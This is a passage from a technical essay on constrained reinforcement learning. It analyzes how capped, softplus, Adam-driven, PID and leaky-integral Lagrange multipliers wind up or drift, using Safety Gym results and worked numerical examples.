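λ* is the rate at which the best return rises as the limit loosens. The safe policy implies that the last ξ units of allowed cost add at most 25 points to the best return, or 2.5 points per unit on average when ξ = 10. Each extra unit of allowed cost adds no more return than the one before, so λ*, the rate at the limit, cannot exceed this average.

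The margin can never exceed d, since cost cannot fall below zero. A strict limit therefore forces the bound up, just as it slows the multiplier's descent. Suppose that a policy with no cost at all earns 5, so that ξ = d, and set the cap equal to the bound. A multiplier at the cap then needs

λ_max/(ηd) = (J* − J_safe)/(ηd²)

updates to fall to zero, even if the cost stays at zero throughout. The table uses η = 0.01 and keeps J* at 30 in every row, although a stricter limit would usually lower it.

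| Cost limit d | Bound on λ*, used as the cap | Updates from the cap to zero | Share of a 500-update run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 4 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 2.5 | 25 | 5% |
| 1 | 25 | 2,500 | 500% |

The cap almost eliminates windup at d = 25, but at d = 1, a cap that is guaranteed to be high enough lets the multiplier rise so far that it could take five times the length of the whole run to come back down.

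J* is also unknown before training, but the return of an agent trained without the constraint can be used instead, because removing the constraint cannot lower the best achievable return. An agent trained only to minimize cost gives estimates of J_safe and ξ. Neither agent is likely to be optimal, so the cap is an estimate, and rounding it up is prudent.

### Projection in later theory

*Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends their 2020 work. The algorithm updates the policy with a natural policy gradient, which measures the size of an update by how much it changes the probabilities of actions, not the network's parameters. It projects λ onto a bounded interval after every step.

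In their version of the problem, the agent must keep a quantity above a limit, which only reverses the signs. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each later step is discounted by a further factor of γ, so no return can exceed 1/(1 − γ). The bound on λ* then becomes 1/((1 − γ)ξ), and the interval runs from 0 to twice that value.

Breaking the limit by x can raise the return by up to λ*x. If the cap C equaled λ*, the penalty might only cancel this gain, and a policy could break the limit by a wide margin and still match J* on the penalized objective. With C ≥ 2λ*, at least half of the penalty remains after the gain, so a policy whose penalized score falls short of J* by at most δ can break the limit by at most 2δ/C.

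With this interval, Ding and colleagues prove that the average shortfall in return after T updates is at most 7/((1 − γ)²√T), for problems with finitely many states and exact gradients. The average violation also shrinks as 1/√T. At γ = 0.99, where returns can reach 100, the bound on the shortfall takes 4.9 billion updates to fall to 1. Real runs may converge much faster, but the theorem does not help a practitioner choose a cap for a 500-update run.

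The theorem's measure of violation also doesn't capture windup, because it averages the signed errors over all updates. A policy that breaks the limit early and stays far below it later can therefore count as compliant. Over-conservative updates even improve this average, though they worsen the return, which the other half of the theorem covers.

Other proofs use the projection for similar reasons. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) uses it to keep the slopes of the objective bounded, which its proof requires, and *Double Duality* (2024) still restricts its multiplier to a bounded interval that contains the best value. *Finite-Time Complexity of Online Primal-Dual Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2021) extends the bound to several constraints. If one policy meets all of them with a margin of at least ξ, then by the argument above, the sum of the best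 multipliers is at most (J* − J_safe)/ξ.

### A cap that is too low or too high

Suppose the hazard-crossing robot can earn a return of at most 20√c with c hazard steps per episode. At the limit of 25 steps it earns 100, and one more step would add about 2 points, so λ* = 2. For any fixed λ, the robot does best with (10/λ)² hazard steps.

A cap of 1 lets the cost settle at 100 steps, four times the limit. The error stays at +75, but at each update the projection removes the multiplier increase that would have corrected it. The running sum therefore loses its main advantage, the ability to remove a steady-state violation. Even a cap of 1.8, only 10% too low, leaves the cost at about 31 steps.

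A cap that is too high reduces reward. Under a cap of 100, a long stretch of early violations could raise λ to 100, and with η = 0.01 the descent to 2 would take 392 updates. A cap of 4, the bound's value if a parked robot has no cost and earns nothing, shortens this to 8 updates. During the descent, the objective favours too much caution. At λ = 4, the robot's best choice is about 6 hazard steps and a return of 50, half the return that the limit permits.

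Neither error can be detected from λ_max alone, because λ* scales with the rewards. With rewards ten times larger, the cap of 4 lets the robot spend 625 of its 1,000 steps in hazards, and with rewards ten times smaller, the same cap is 20 times too high. A cap computed from (J* − J_safe)/ξ scales with the rewards too, because both returns do. Libraries can also normalize rewards during training, which changes the units of λ without changing the task.

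The scale can also matter within a single run. Tessler and colleagues point out that returns grow during training, so a large fixed penalty may make the agent attend only to the constraint at first and converge quickly to a poor local solution. A multiplier that winds up to its cap in the first few updates can have the same effect, even if the cap suits a fully trained agent.

### When no policy meets the limit

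The bound on λ* assumes that a strictly safe policy exists. *A Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm with Downside Risk Constraints* (2020) notes that whether any policy complies depends on the task, the cost function and the limit d. Someone who sets d without knowing the lowest achievable cost can easily choose a limit that no policy can meet.

Suppose hazards surround the robot's starting point and every policy takes at least 30 hazard steps, while d = 25. The error is then at least 5 at every update. With η = 0.01, λ rises by at least 0.05 per update, so it reaches at least 25 after 500 updates and keeps rising. No λ* exists, because raising λ increases the penalty on every policy.

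After those 500 updates, the usual division by 1 + λ leaves the reward with less than 4% of the total weight. The agent then almost only minimizes cost, even when a small further reduction means giving up a lot of reward. The growth of λ is not quite windup in the usual sense, because the constraint is still violated. But if someone later relaxes the limit to an achievable value, the accumulated sum still has to unwind.

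A cap stops the multiplier from growing, so once it reaches λ_max the penalty stays fixed there. λ_max then determines how much reward the agent will give up to reduce an unavoidable violation, so choosing it is a value judgement about how much harm matters relative to reward, rather than a technical one.

When λ stays at its cap and the cost stays above d, the limit may be impossible to meet, the cap may be below λ*, or the agent may have failed to learn a compliant policy. In the 2018 experiments, Humanoid exceeded its torque limit even at λ = 100, yet RCPO reached 24.3%, so a compliant policy existed and the agent trained at λ = 100 had failed to find it. Training an agent on cost alone helps tell these cases apart. If its cost falls below d, the limit is achievable, and raising the cap is worth trying. If it doesn't, a better learner may still be able to meet the limit. A limit can also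 be achievable on average but not from certain states.

### Caps in current libraries

In OmniSafe, the lagrangian_upper_bound setting clips the gradient-ascent multiplier λ to the interval from zero to the bound. It defaults to None, so λ has no cap unless the user sets one. The library's guide to Lagrangian methods does not include the setting in its list of options.

The PID version of the multiplier, which adds proportional and derivative terms, has a different setting, penalty_max. According to OmniSafe's source code, penalty_max limits only the final multiplier, while the integral term has a floor at zero and no ceiling. This version therefore has the same fault as the cruise controller, whose throttle stopped at 1 while its accumulated error kept growing.

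Suppose the cap is 10, the integral gain is 0.01 and d = 25. After 30 updates at a cost of 125, the integral has risen from 0 to 30, while the multiplier has stopped at 10. If the cost then drops to zero, the multiplier stays at 10 for 80 updates while the integral falls from 30 to 10. It then takes another 32 updates to reach 2. With projection, λ would have been 10 when the violations ended and would have reached 2 after only 32 updates. This example omits the proportional and derivative terms, which would change the figures somewhat.

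The code ignores the penalty_max cap when either normalization option, sum_norm or diff_norm, is switched on. With diff_norm, it also keeps both the integral and the multiplier between 0 and 1, so the integral can no longer grow without limit.

The choice of optimizer also matters. An example in the documentation of SafePO, another library of safe learning algorithms, uses Adam, which divides each step by a running estimate of the errors' size. The example sets d = 25, starts λ at 0.001 and updates it once per epoch with a step size of 0.035. Each update therefore moves λ by at most roughly 0.035, however large the violation, and λ takes about 57 epochs to reach 2. The formula λ_max/(ηd) no longer applies, and a descent from 25 would take at least about 700 epochs.

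Adam also keeps a running average of recent errors. With its usual settings, ten errors of +100 followed by errors of −25 leave this average positive for another 12 updates, so λ keeps rising even though the robot is now perfectly safe. A cap applied after Adam's step would stop the rise but would not clear the average, so λ would stay at the cap for those updates.

Published experiments that vary only the cap seem to be missing, but a user's report describes what may be the effect of a low cap in CUP, an algorithm that improves the reward first and then corrects for cost. In *Issues about cup* on GitHub, GoodEureka writes that the implementation caps λ at 0.2, that training reaches this value very quickly, and that the algorithm then fails to reduce the cost and behaves like plain PPO. A cap below λ* would have this effect, but the user also reports that a limit on the size of policy updates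 usually stops the cost correction after a single step, which could produce the same result. Raising the cap without changing that limit would separate the two explanations. BCPPO's cap of 50 is 250 times higher, but without the reward and cost scales of both systems, the ratio doesn't show which cap is closer to its λ*.

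## The softplus multiplier in Safety Gym (2019)

The standard update clips the multiplier λ at zero. The Lagrangian agents that OpenAI published with Safety Gym instead use the smooth function softplus, which makes λ behave differently after a long period of compliance.

### The benchmark and its baselines

Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) introduced Safety Gym in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to state safety requirements. They argued that a designer who picks a fixed penalty cannot tell in advance how safe the agent will be. If the penalty is too small, the agent will be unsafe, and if it is too severe, the agent may not learn anything.

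The suite combines three robots with three tasks. Point turns and moves in a plane, Car has two driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs with three controls each. The tasks are to reach a series of goals, press the correct buttons, or push a box to a target. Each combination comes in two difficulty levels, which makes 18 environments. Nine further versions without hazards are for debugging. The layout changes at random in every episode. The cost at each step is 1 if the robot does anything unsafe, such as entering a hazard or pressing the wrong button, and 0 otherwise.

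Ray and colleagues set d = 25 in every experiment, with episodes of 1,000 steps. They trained Point and Car for 10 million steps in batches of 30,000, and Doggo for 100 million in batches of 60,000. If λ changes once per batch, that makes about 333 updates for Point and Car and 1,667 for Doggo.

The Safety Gym paper compared five algorithms, with three random seeds each. PPO and TRPO (trust region policy optimization) ignored the cost. TRPO strictly limits how far each update may move the policy. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian added a learned multiplier. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) solves a small constrained problem at every policy update and calculates its penalty from scratch.

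### Results against PPO and CPO

To average across environments, Ray and colleagues divided each agent's final return by the return of plain PPO. They also divided each agent's excess over the cost limit by PPO's excess, counting the excess as zero for agents within the limit. If the limit is 25 unsafe steps per episode and PPO incurs 125, a normalized violation of 0.026 is 2.6 steps over the limit. Each cell of the table gives the normalized return, then the normalized violation.

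| Environments | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 0.24, 0.026 | 0.331, 0.018 | 0.784, 0.593 |
| Level 1 | 0.354, 0.034 | 0.509, 0.024 | 0.946, 0.757 |
| Level 2 | 0.126, 0.019 | 0.153, 0.013 | 0.621, 0.428 |
| Point | 0.348, 0.054 | 0.565, 0.014 | 1.005, 0.353 |
| Car | 0.373, 0.004 | 0.374, 0.022 | 0.794, 0.361 |
| Doggo | 0.0, 0.021 | 0.054, 0.019 | 0.552, 1.065 |

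The Lagrangian agents roughly met the limit, while CPO exceeded it in almost every environment. This contradicted the 2017 paper that introduced CPO. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's violations to approximation errors in its updates.

Much of the difference probably comes from the multiplier's running sum of past constraint errors. CPO's penalty keeps no such sum, so it cannot wind up, but it also cannot correct an error that recurs at every update, which a Lagrangian multiplier can do.

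Ray and colleagues tuned these 2019 agents by hand, and they warn against treating the figures as the best each method can do. The figures also can't show how much of the lost return comes from windup, because some of the loss comes from the constraint itself and the paper plots return, cost and cost rate but not λ. The violation score is zero both for a robot that uses 24 of its 25 permitted steps and for one that stays still in a corner.

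The Doggo results look most like over-conservative collapse. The robot learned to walk with PPO but earned no return on average with PPO-Lagrangian. Ray and colleagues say only that the constrained agents struggled to learn safe locomotion. Windup may have contributed, but a penalty that suits a trained robot could also discourage an untrained one that stumbles into hazards before it earns any reward. λ had five times as many updates in which to fall for Doggo as for the other robots, so slow unwinding seems unlikely to be the whole explanation.

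Two of the evaluation rules favour caution. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that breaks the cost limit below every agent that meets it. With a limit of d = 25, a parked robot therefore ranks above one that earns a high return at a cost of 26. They also recommend using the cost rate, the average cost per step over all of training, to measure safety during learning. The target rate at this limit is 0.025. A robot that spends 125 steps per episode in hazards for ten batches and then parks for forty meets this target exactly, although its cost per episode is never close to 25.

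### What softplus does

The paper describes the Lagrangian method in outline and doesn't specify how λ stays positive or which optimizer and step size adjust it. The softplus form belongs to the accompanying code, Safety Starter Agents, which OpenAI released with its announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019). The code stores a free parameter x, which can take any value, and computes

λ = softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ).

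The table compares this function with clipping at zero and with another common choice, λ = eˣ.

| Free parameter x | Clipped at zero | Softplus | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10.00 | 22,026 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.13 | 7.39 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 1 |
| −5 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| −10 | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

For large x, softplus is almost the identity, so it does not prevent windup. In the earlier example, η = 0.01, d = 25 and the cost is 125 for ten updates. If x starts at 0 and each update adds η(J_C − d) to it, x reaches 10, and so does λ. Once the cost drops to zero, x falls by 0.25 per update. λ then takes 33 updates to fall to 2, where x is 1.85, compared with 32 for the clipped multiplier.

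Unlike a clipped multiplier, the softplus λ approaches zero but never reaches it, though the remaining penalty is negligible once x is below −5. x also keeps falling while the cost is below the limit, even after a clipped multiplier would have stopped at zero.

### The drift below zero

A robot that can barely move may meet the limit for a long time because it seldom reaches a hazard. Suppose its cost is zero for 400 updates, starting from x = 0. With the same η and d, x falls to −100. If the robot then learns to drive fast and spends 125 steps per episode in hazards, x rises by 1 per update, and λ takes 102 updates to reach 2, compared with two updates for a clipped multiplier.

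Milder violations last longer because x rises more slowly. At a cost of 35, x rises by only 0.1 per update, so even from x = −10, λ would take 119 updates to reach 2, compared with 20 for a clipped multiplier.

This is windup in the opposite direction. The cruise controller would show it on a long descent, where the accumulated error keeps falling after the throttle has closed. When the road levels out, the controller would be late to open the throttle. In reinforcement learning, the delay makes the agent unsafe instead of over-cautious. Ordinary windup can lead to this reverse windup. If a high multiplier makes the robot stop moving, and it stays still after λ has come down, x keeps falling. If the robot later starts exploring again, it faces almost no penalty.

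The drift corresponds to a kind of credit. If the update adds η(J_C − d) to x and nothing clips x, then

x_end − x_start = η × (sum of J_C − d over all updates).

Whenever x returns to its starting value, the average cost over the intervening updates is exactly d. A long period of compliance therefore gives the agent an allowance for later violations, which the cost rate would not reveal. Clipping at zero removes this allowance. This is safer if the limit applies to every policy the agent uses, not just to the average over training.

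Gradient ascent on λ can instead pass through the softplus function. The chain rule then multiplies each change in x by the slope of softplus:

x ← x + η(J_C − d)/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The slope of the softplus is close to 1 when x is large, so windup is the same as before. When x is very negative, the slope is almost equal to λ, so x hardly moves. After the same 400 compliant updates, x is only about −4.6 and λ is still 0.01.

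The small slope that slows the fall in x also slows its recovery. When violations start, the first update raises x by only 0.01, and λ takes about 105 updates to reach 2, slightly more than under the first rule. This is because x − e⁻ˣ now accumulates the error as x did under the first rule. Both rules store the same credit, so switching between them does not solve the problem, but putting a floor under x does. With the first rule and a floor of −5, the residual penalty is a harmless 0.007, and λ reaches 2 after seven updates when the cost is 125.

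Ray and colleagues do not discuss this drift, and their results don't show whether it happened. The drift needs a long stretch below the limit followed by new violations, and a task that violates the limit from the start and then settles near it would not produce that pattern.

### The exponential alternative

The exponential form, λ = eˣ, also keeps λ positive, but λ grows much faster because adding η(J_C − d) to x multiplies λ instead of adding to it. The ten bad updates in the example would raise λ from 1 to 22,026. Each compliant update then removes 22% of λ, so λ needs only 38 updates to fall to 2. For the first 31 of those updates, λ is above 10 and the reward has less than a tenth of the total weight.

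Practical code limits these jumps. The tutorial *Safe Reinforcement Learning Teaches Agents to Optimize Without Violating Constraints* (2026) trains the logarithm of λ with the Adam optimizer at a step size of 0.01. While the errors stay steady, λ changes by about 1% per update, so it takes about 160 updates to go from 2 to 10 and another 160 to return to 2.

Changing λ by percentages suits a quantity with no natural scale, because λ takes as long to go from 2 to 10 as from 20 to 100. But a low starting value is a disadvantage, since λ would take 760 updates to reach 2 from 0.001, the starting value in SafePO's documentation. When x is below zero, it drifts just as it does with softplus, because the two functions are almost identical there.

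### What Adam adds

According to its documentation, SafePO adjusts λ with Adam to make the updates smoother. *Safety-Gymnasium* lists Adam with a step size of 0.035 for the multipliers of PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and RCPO. OmniSafe lets users choose the optimizer in the configuration, although its guide shows the plain gradient-ascent rule.

Writing g for the error J_C − d, Adam keeps two running averages:

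m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.999v + 0.001g².

Adam changes λ by ηm/√v, where m and v are running averages of the gradient and its square, corrected so that they aren't too small at the start. Dividing by √v keeps each step about η long while the errors are steady. This limits early windup but also slows the response to a serious violation.

Both averages delay the fall of λ. Suppose the cost is 125 for twenty updates and zero afterward, so that the errors are +100 and then −25. During the violations, λ gains 0.035 per update, or 0.70 in total, and m reaches about 88. After the cost drops to zero, m stays positive for another 14 updates, during which λ gains another 0.18.

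The multiplier then falls slowly at first because v still contains the large early errors. With a decay factor of 0.999, these take about a thousand updates to fade, which is longer than many training runs. Fifty updates after the last violation, √v is still 57, more than twice the current error, and the downward step is 0.015 instead of 0.035.

The table compares this with plain gradient ascent at a step size of 0.00035, which gives the same rise during the violations. Both columns show how far λ is above its starting value.

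| Updates since the last violation | Adam | Plain gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 14 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| 80 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Both methods return λ to its starting value after about 80 updates, but Adam keeps it higher throughout. Most of the asymmetry between rise and fall remains under Adam, because its memory of past errors offsets the effect of its full-size steps for steady errors.

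Adam helps when the limit is strict. With d = 1 and ten updates at a cost of 125, λ gains 0.35 during the violations and about 0.31 more over the next 41 updates, because errors of −1 hardly reduce the momentum. λ returns to its starting value about 480 updates after the last violation, compared with 1,240 for plain gradient ascent. In a run of 500 updates, it would still be above its starting value almost the whole time.

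In OmniSafe's code, clipping λ at zero leaves Adam's averages unchanged, as a cap does. If a long safe period has brought m to −25 and the cost then settles at 30, five steps over the limit, λ stays at zero for 17 more updates while m recovers. If the cost is instead 100 steps over the limit, the delay is only two updates.

Adam also makes the softplus parameter x drift down faster relative to its recovery. If the cost is zero for 300 updates, x falls by 0.035 per update, from 0 to −10.5. When the cost jumps to 125, the first steps up are larger than 0.035 because √v is still small, but they shrink as v grows. λ takes about 200 updates to reach 2, compared with about 31 for a multiplier that starts at zero with the same optimizer history. These figures assume that Adam works directly on x and that the cost stays at 125 until λ reaches 2, though a real agent would probably start to respond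 earlier.

### One name for several multipliers

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium popularized PPO-Lagrangian as a baseline. The name doesn't specify how the multiplier is updated, and implementations differ. FSRL, another library for safe reinforcement learning, uses a PID controller by default in its PPO-Lagrangian agent and sets the cost limit to 10 instead of 25.

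Step sizes are not comparable across these systems. Safety-Gymnasium lists a multiplier step size of 0.78 for MAPPO-Lagrangian, a version for several cooperating agents that uses plain gradient steps. This is 22 times the 0.035 of the Adam-based methods, but only plain gradient steps grow with the error. At 0.78, an error of 100 would raise λ by 78 in a single update, and an error of 0.01 would raise it by less than 0.01. A weak PPO-Lagrangian baseline may therefore be the result of a slow or wound-up multiplier, and readers can judge this only if the paper gives the optimizer, the step size, the starting value and the units of cost.

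## The PID multiplier's integral term and a version that forgets (2020, 2022)

OmniSafe's PID multiplier implements a 2020 update by Stooke and colleagues that adds two terms to the running sum of constraint errors. Both terms affect how much harm a wound-up sum can do. A 2022 method changes the sum itself so that old violations gradually count for less. This shortens windup but can leave the cost permanently above the limit.

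### The PID update

At each update, the algorithm measures the cost J_C and computes

Δ = J_C − d

I ← max(0, I + Δ)

∂ = max(0, J_C − J_prev)

λ ← max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂),

where J_prev is the cost at the previous update. The proportional and integral terms work as in the car-following task, and the derivative term, K_D ∂, reacts only when the cost is rising. With K_P = K_D = 0, the rule is gradient ascent with step size K_I.

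The integral I cannot go below zero, so a long period of compliance doesn't build up an allowance for later violations, as it does with the softplus parameter. But the published algorithm and OmniSafe's code set no upper limit on I, so the integral itself unwinds as slowly as under gradient ascent. Stooke and colleagues' experiments mainly concern the other two terms.

Some later papers call the floor at zero "anti-windup", which can mislead readers looking for protection against over-caution. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (2024) uses the term this way and puts no ceiling on the integral. *SPPID* (2026) uses "integrator windup" for an integral that drifts down without bound while the constraint is inactive. A floor stops that drift but does not correct an integral that has grown too large.

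### How the proportional term offsets a high integral

While the cost is above the limit, K_P Δ adds to λ. Once the cost drops below the limit, the same term subtracts from λ, although I is still almost as large as before.

Stooke and colleagues used K_P = 1 and K_I = 0.01 in one of their experiments. With these gains and d = 25, ten updates at a cost of 125 raise the integral's contribution to 10. If the cost then falls to zero, the proportional term contributes −25 and λ drops to zero immediately. Under gradient ascent, λ would have taken 32 updates to fall to 2.

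The proportional term can subtract at most K_P d, because the cost cannot fall below zero. It cancels the whole integral term only if I is at most K_P d/K_I. The table uses the same gains and the same ten bad updates.

| Cost limit d | Integral's contribution after ten updates at cost 125 | Largest reduction, K_P d | λ after the first update at zero cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 25 | 0 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 10 | 1.4 |
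| 1 | 12.4 | 1 | 11.4 |

At d = 1, λ still takes 940 updates to fall to 2, compared with 1,040 under gradient ascent. As in the car-following task, the proportional term helps least under strict limits.

The proportional term also lowers λ by less as the robot starts to use its allowance again. Suppose, as before, that the robot can earn at most 20√c with c hazard steps and that λ* = 2 at the limit of 25. With the integral contributing 9.75, a slowly changing policy would settle near 17.6 hazard steps, where λ is about 2.4 and the return is 84. Under gradient ascent, λ would be 9.75, and the best policy would take about one hazard step and earn about 20. The proportional term thus turns a near standstill into a moderate safety margin, but the integral drains more slowly than under gradient ascent because the robot stays closer to the limit.

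The proportional term can also lower λ before the constraint holds. In *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) work out when this happens for a controller with no derivative term. In the notation used here, and without smoothing, λ falls whenever the violation shrinks between two updates by more than K_I/K_P times its new size, which is 1% with the gains above. If the cost drops from 125 to 75 under a limit of 25, λ falls by 49.5 although the cost is still three times the limit, whereas gradient ascent would have raised λ by 0.5.

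The derivative term probably hinders recovery. When Stooke and colleagues raised the cost limit partway through training, from 10 to 35 in one environment and from 50 to 100 in another, derivative control made the cost rise more gradually towards the new limit and overshoot it less. This helps an operator who wants warning before the cost reaches the limit. But a parked robot's cost also rises when it starts to move again, so the derivative term would raise the penalty just as the robot begins to recover. Stooke and colleagues did not test this case.

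### The gain experiments on the four-legged robot

A higher K_I speeds up the descent of λ, but also its climb. Stooke and colleagues tested a high gain on Doggo in the first level of the button task with a cost limit of 200. They compared three controllers over 40 million steps:

| Controller | Cost | Return | Weight on cost, λ/(1 + λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integral only, K_I = 0.001 | Oscillates | High, with swings | Rises and falls slowly |
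| Integral only, K_I = 0.1 | No oscillation | Lower | Jumps between its extremes |
| Integral with K_I = 0.001, plus a proportional term | Oscillation mostly gone | High | Relatively steady |

With the high gain, the weight on cost swung so widely that the agent often learned almost entirely from cost or almost entirely from reward. Stooke and colleagues attribute the lower returns to these swings. The steadier controller let the agent learn from reward at every update.

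Noise in the cost estimate explains why the high gain behaves this way. Each batch has 13,312 steps, so only about 13 episodes of 1,000 steps end in it, and their average cost varies from batch to batch. If this average differs from the limit by 50, λ changes by 5 at K_I = 0.1 and by 0.05 at K_I = 0.001. Starting from zero, an increase of 5 raises the weight on cost to 0.83 in one update. The published settings also scale cost by 1/10. If this scaling applies to the multiplier's input, both changes in λ are ten times smaller, but their ratio is the same.

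The multiplier λ moved too quickly in both directions instead of staying too high, so this loss of reward is not windup. Windup was also very unlikely in this experiment, because under a limit of 200 the integral can fall by 200 per update.

A wider comparison on Doggo's second goal level used proportional gains of 0.25 and 1, with a cost limit of 50 and four runs per setting. Both gains removed most of the oscillation for K_I above 0.0001 and kept returns relatively high for K_I below 0.1. A user can therefore choose a small K_I without large swings in cost. A smaller K_I also raises the threshold K_P d/K_I, so the proportional term can offset a larger integral.

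The study's safety score adds up only violations, so a robot that stays still scores perfectly, and only the returns could reveal over-conservative collapse. The lowest limit in the main comparisons was 25, and the study left open how the PID multiplier behaves under a limit near zero, where the bound on unwinding matters most.

### An integral that forgets

In *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, Hengrui Zhang and colleagues at Beijing Jiaotong University warn about tight constraints and unsafe starting policies. Their algorithm, CDMPO, first used a PID multiplier, but λ still oscillated.

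Their replacement, which they call the weighted average PID multiplier (WAPID), updates the integral by

int ← int + w(δ − int),

where δ is the current error and w is a constant between 0 and 1. Each update keeps a share 1 − w of the old integral and adds a share w of the new error. An error from n updates ago therefore counts with weight w(1 − w)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero. With w = 0.01, an error loses half its weight in 69 updates.

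This removes the cause of the slow descent. The weighted average loses a fixed share of itself at every update, so a large integral falls quickly even if d is close to zero. It also always stays between −d and the largest error it has received.

The main text gives no value for w. The choice matters because CDMPO updates λ after every gradient step on the policy, not after every batch of episodes. With w = 0.01, the integral would cover roughly the last hundred gradient steps.

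The paper's algorithm listing differs from its equation. The listing gives the update as I ← I + w·max(0, Δ − I), which adds nothing when the error is below the integral, so the integral could never fall and windup would be permanent. This is probably a misprint, because the equation and its expansion into a weighted average both allow the integral to fall, but someone who copies the listing would get the opposite of the intended effect.

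### The lasting violation

The price of forgetting follows from the formula. Once training has settled, the integral no longer changes, so w(δ − int) = 0 and int = δ. The cost is constant too, so the derivative term is zero, which leaves

λ = K_P δ + K_I δ = (K_P + K_I)δ.

If the task needs a multiplier of λ*, the error must therefore settle at

δ = λ*/(K_P + K_I).

With λ* = 2 and gains that sum to 0.5, the cost settles at about 29, which is 4 above the limit of 25. The exact figure is slightly lower because a robot allowed more hazard steps needs a smaller penalty to stay where it is. For the robot that can earn 20√c, it would be 28.7.

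If the error stayed at zero, the weighted average and the penalty would both decay to zero. In steady state, WAPID therefore behaves exactly like the penalty method in the car-following task, with a proportional gain of K_P + K_I.

The constant w affects the result indirectly, although it does not appear in the formula for δ. Each new error changes λ by K_I w δ through the integral, so a user who wants the same response to new errors must raise K_I as w falls. The table uses K_I w = 0.01, K_P = 0 and d = 1, repeats the ten updates at a cost of 125, and assumes zero cost during the descent.

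| w | K_I | Peak of λ | Updates to fall to λ* = 2 | Lasting violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sum | 0.01 | 12.4 | 1,040 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 12.3 | 622 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 11.9 | 145 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 8.1 | 13 | 20 |

The setting that almost eliminates windup lets the cost settle near 21 when the limit is 1. At w = 0.001 the violation is small, but the descent takes longer than a 500-update run. Windup does the most harm under strict limits, where a lasting violation of a given size is also largest relative to the limit.

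Engineers in neighbouring fields accept the same trade-off. *A Control Perspective on Training PINNs* (2025) uses a "leaky" integral for the multipliers of physics-informed neural networks, which learn to solve differential equations. It warns that the steady-state error may stay above zero and that strong forgetting approximates proportional control. In adaptive control, where a controller adjusts its own parameters during operation, leakage stops the parameters from drifting. *Fixed-Time Resilient Integral Reinforcement Learning for Input-Constrained Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2026) includes leakage as an optional safeguard and notes that it pulls the parameters towards zero instead of towards their best values.

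A user could compensate by training against a lower limit. In the first example, a target of 21 would bring the cost to 25. But the right offset depends on λ*, which scales with the rewards, so if every reward were ten times larger, the cost would settle 40 above the target instead of 4. Stooke and colleagues use a technique that could make the offset more predictable. They multiply the cost gradient by the ratio of the reward gradient's length to the cost gradient's length, which encourages λ* to stay near 1. Learning was nearly identical when they scaled the rewards of one task by 0.1, 1 and 10. The user could also lower the target step by step until the measured cost reaches the real limit, but this amounts to adding an ordinary integral again.

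### What the WAPID ablation supports

Zhang and colleagues compared three multipliers inside CDMPO on Safety Gym's goal task, using the Car robot, a cost limit of 25 and 10 million training steps per agent. The PID version often broke the limit, and its reward was erratic. The proportional-only version earned little reward, which they attribute to steady-state error. WAPID met the limit and earned good reward.

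The comparison supports WAPID as a way to steady this algorithm, but it is weak evidence about windup. Frequent violations suggest oscillation, whereas a wound-up integral would keep the cost far below the limit. The published curves don't include the integral or λ, so they don't show which fault WAPID removed.

The explanation for the proportional version is also puzzling, because a proportional term can supply a penalty only while the estimated cost exceeds the limit. Its steady-state error should therefore allow extra cost and extra reward, not reduce the reward. If steady-state error did spoil that version, it should affect WAPID too, though less if K_I adds much to the total gain.

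The cost estimate may explain both results. CDMPO computes the error from a critic that predicts future cost, and it trains this critic to predict higher costs for actions the current policy would choose. If the multiplier uses predictions that are too high, the estimated cost can be above the limit while the true cost is below it. This would hide WAPID's lasting violation and could make the proportional version too cautious.

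CDMPO also samples several candidate actions before each step and takes the one with the lowest predicted cost. Without the cautious critic training, raising the number of candidates from 1 to 5 to 10 reduced the violations during training from 109 to 74 to 60. Adding that training with 10 candidates reduced them to 20. The sampling and the critic training, rather than the multiplier, may be responsible for much of the compliance. A clean test would vary only w in a plain Lagrangian algorithm and record the final cost from real episodes.

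### Smoothing the measured cost

A running average can also enter the update before the integral, as a filter on the noisy cost:

m ← a·m + (1 − a)·J_C.

Replacing J_C with this smoothed cost m in the ordinary sum does not cause a lasting violation. When the cost is constant, m equals it, so the sum still grows until the cost reaches the limit. Smoothing the input does not make the integral discount older terms, although the two formulas look alike.

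With a = 0.95, noise that is independent between updates is about a sixth as large in m as in J_C, but m also reacts late. Suppose that m starts at the first measurement, and that the cost is 125 for ten updates under a limit of 25 and then falls to zero. The smoothed cost stays above 25 for another 31 updates, so the sum keeps growing even though the cost is zero. With K_I = 0.01 and only the integral term, λ climbs from 10 to about 21 in that time. It falls to 2 only 127 updates after the cost reaches zero, which is four times as long as without smoothing.

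If m starts at zero instead, the delay occurs at the beginning. After the ten bad updates, λ is only about 0.9 rather than 10, and the weak penalty would probably let the violations last longer.

Published controllers mostly avoid this by smoothing the proportional and derivative terms and summing the raw errors in the integral. Stooke and colleagues used smoothing constants of 0.95 for the proportional term and 0.9 for the derivative term, and they measured the rise in cost over 15 updates instead of one. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* uses the same design, although its table of settings omits the smoothing constants. OmniSafe has a separate smoothing setting for each of the two terms.

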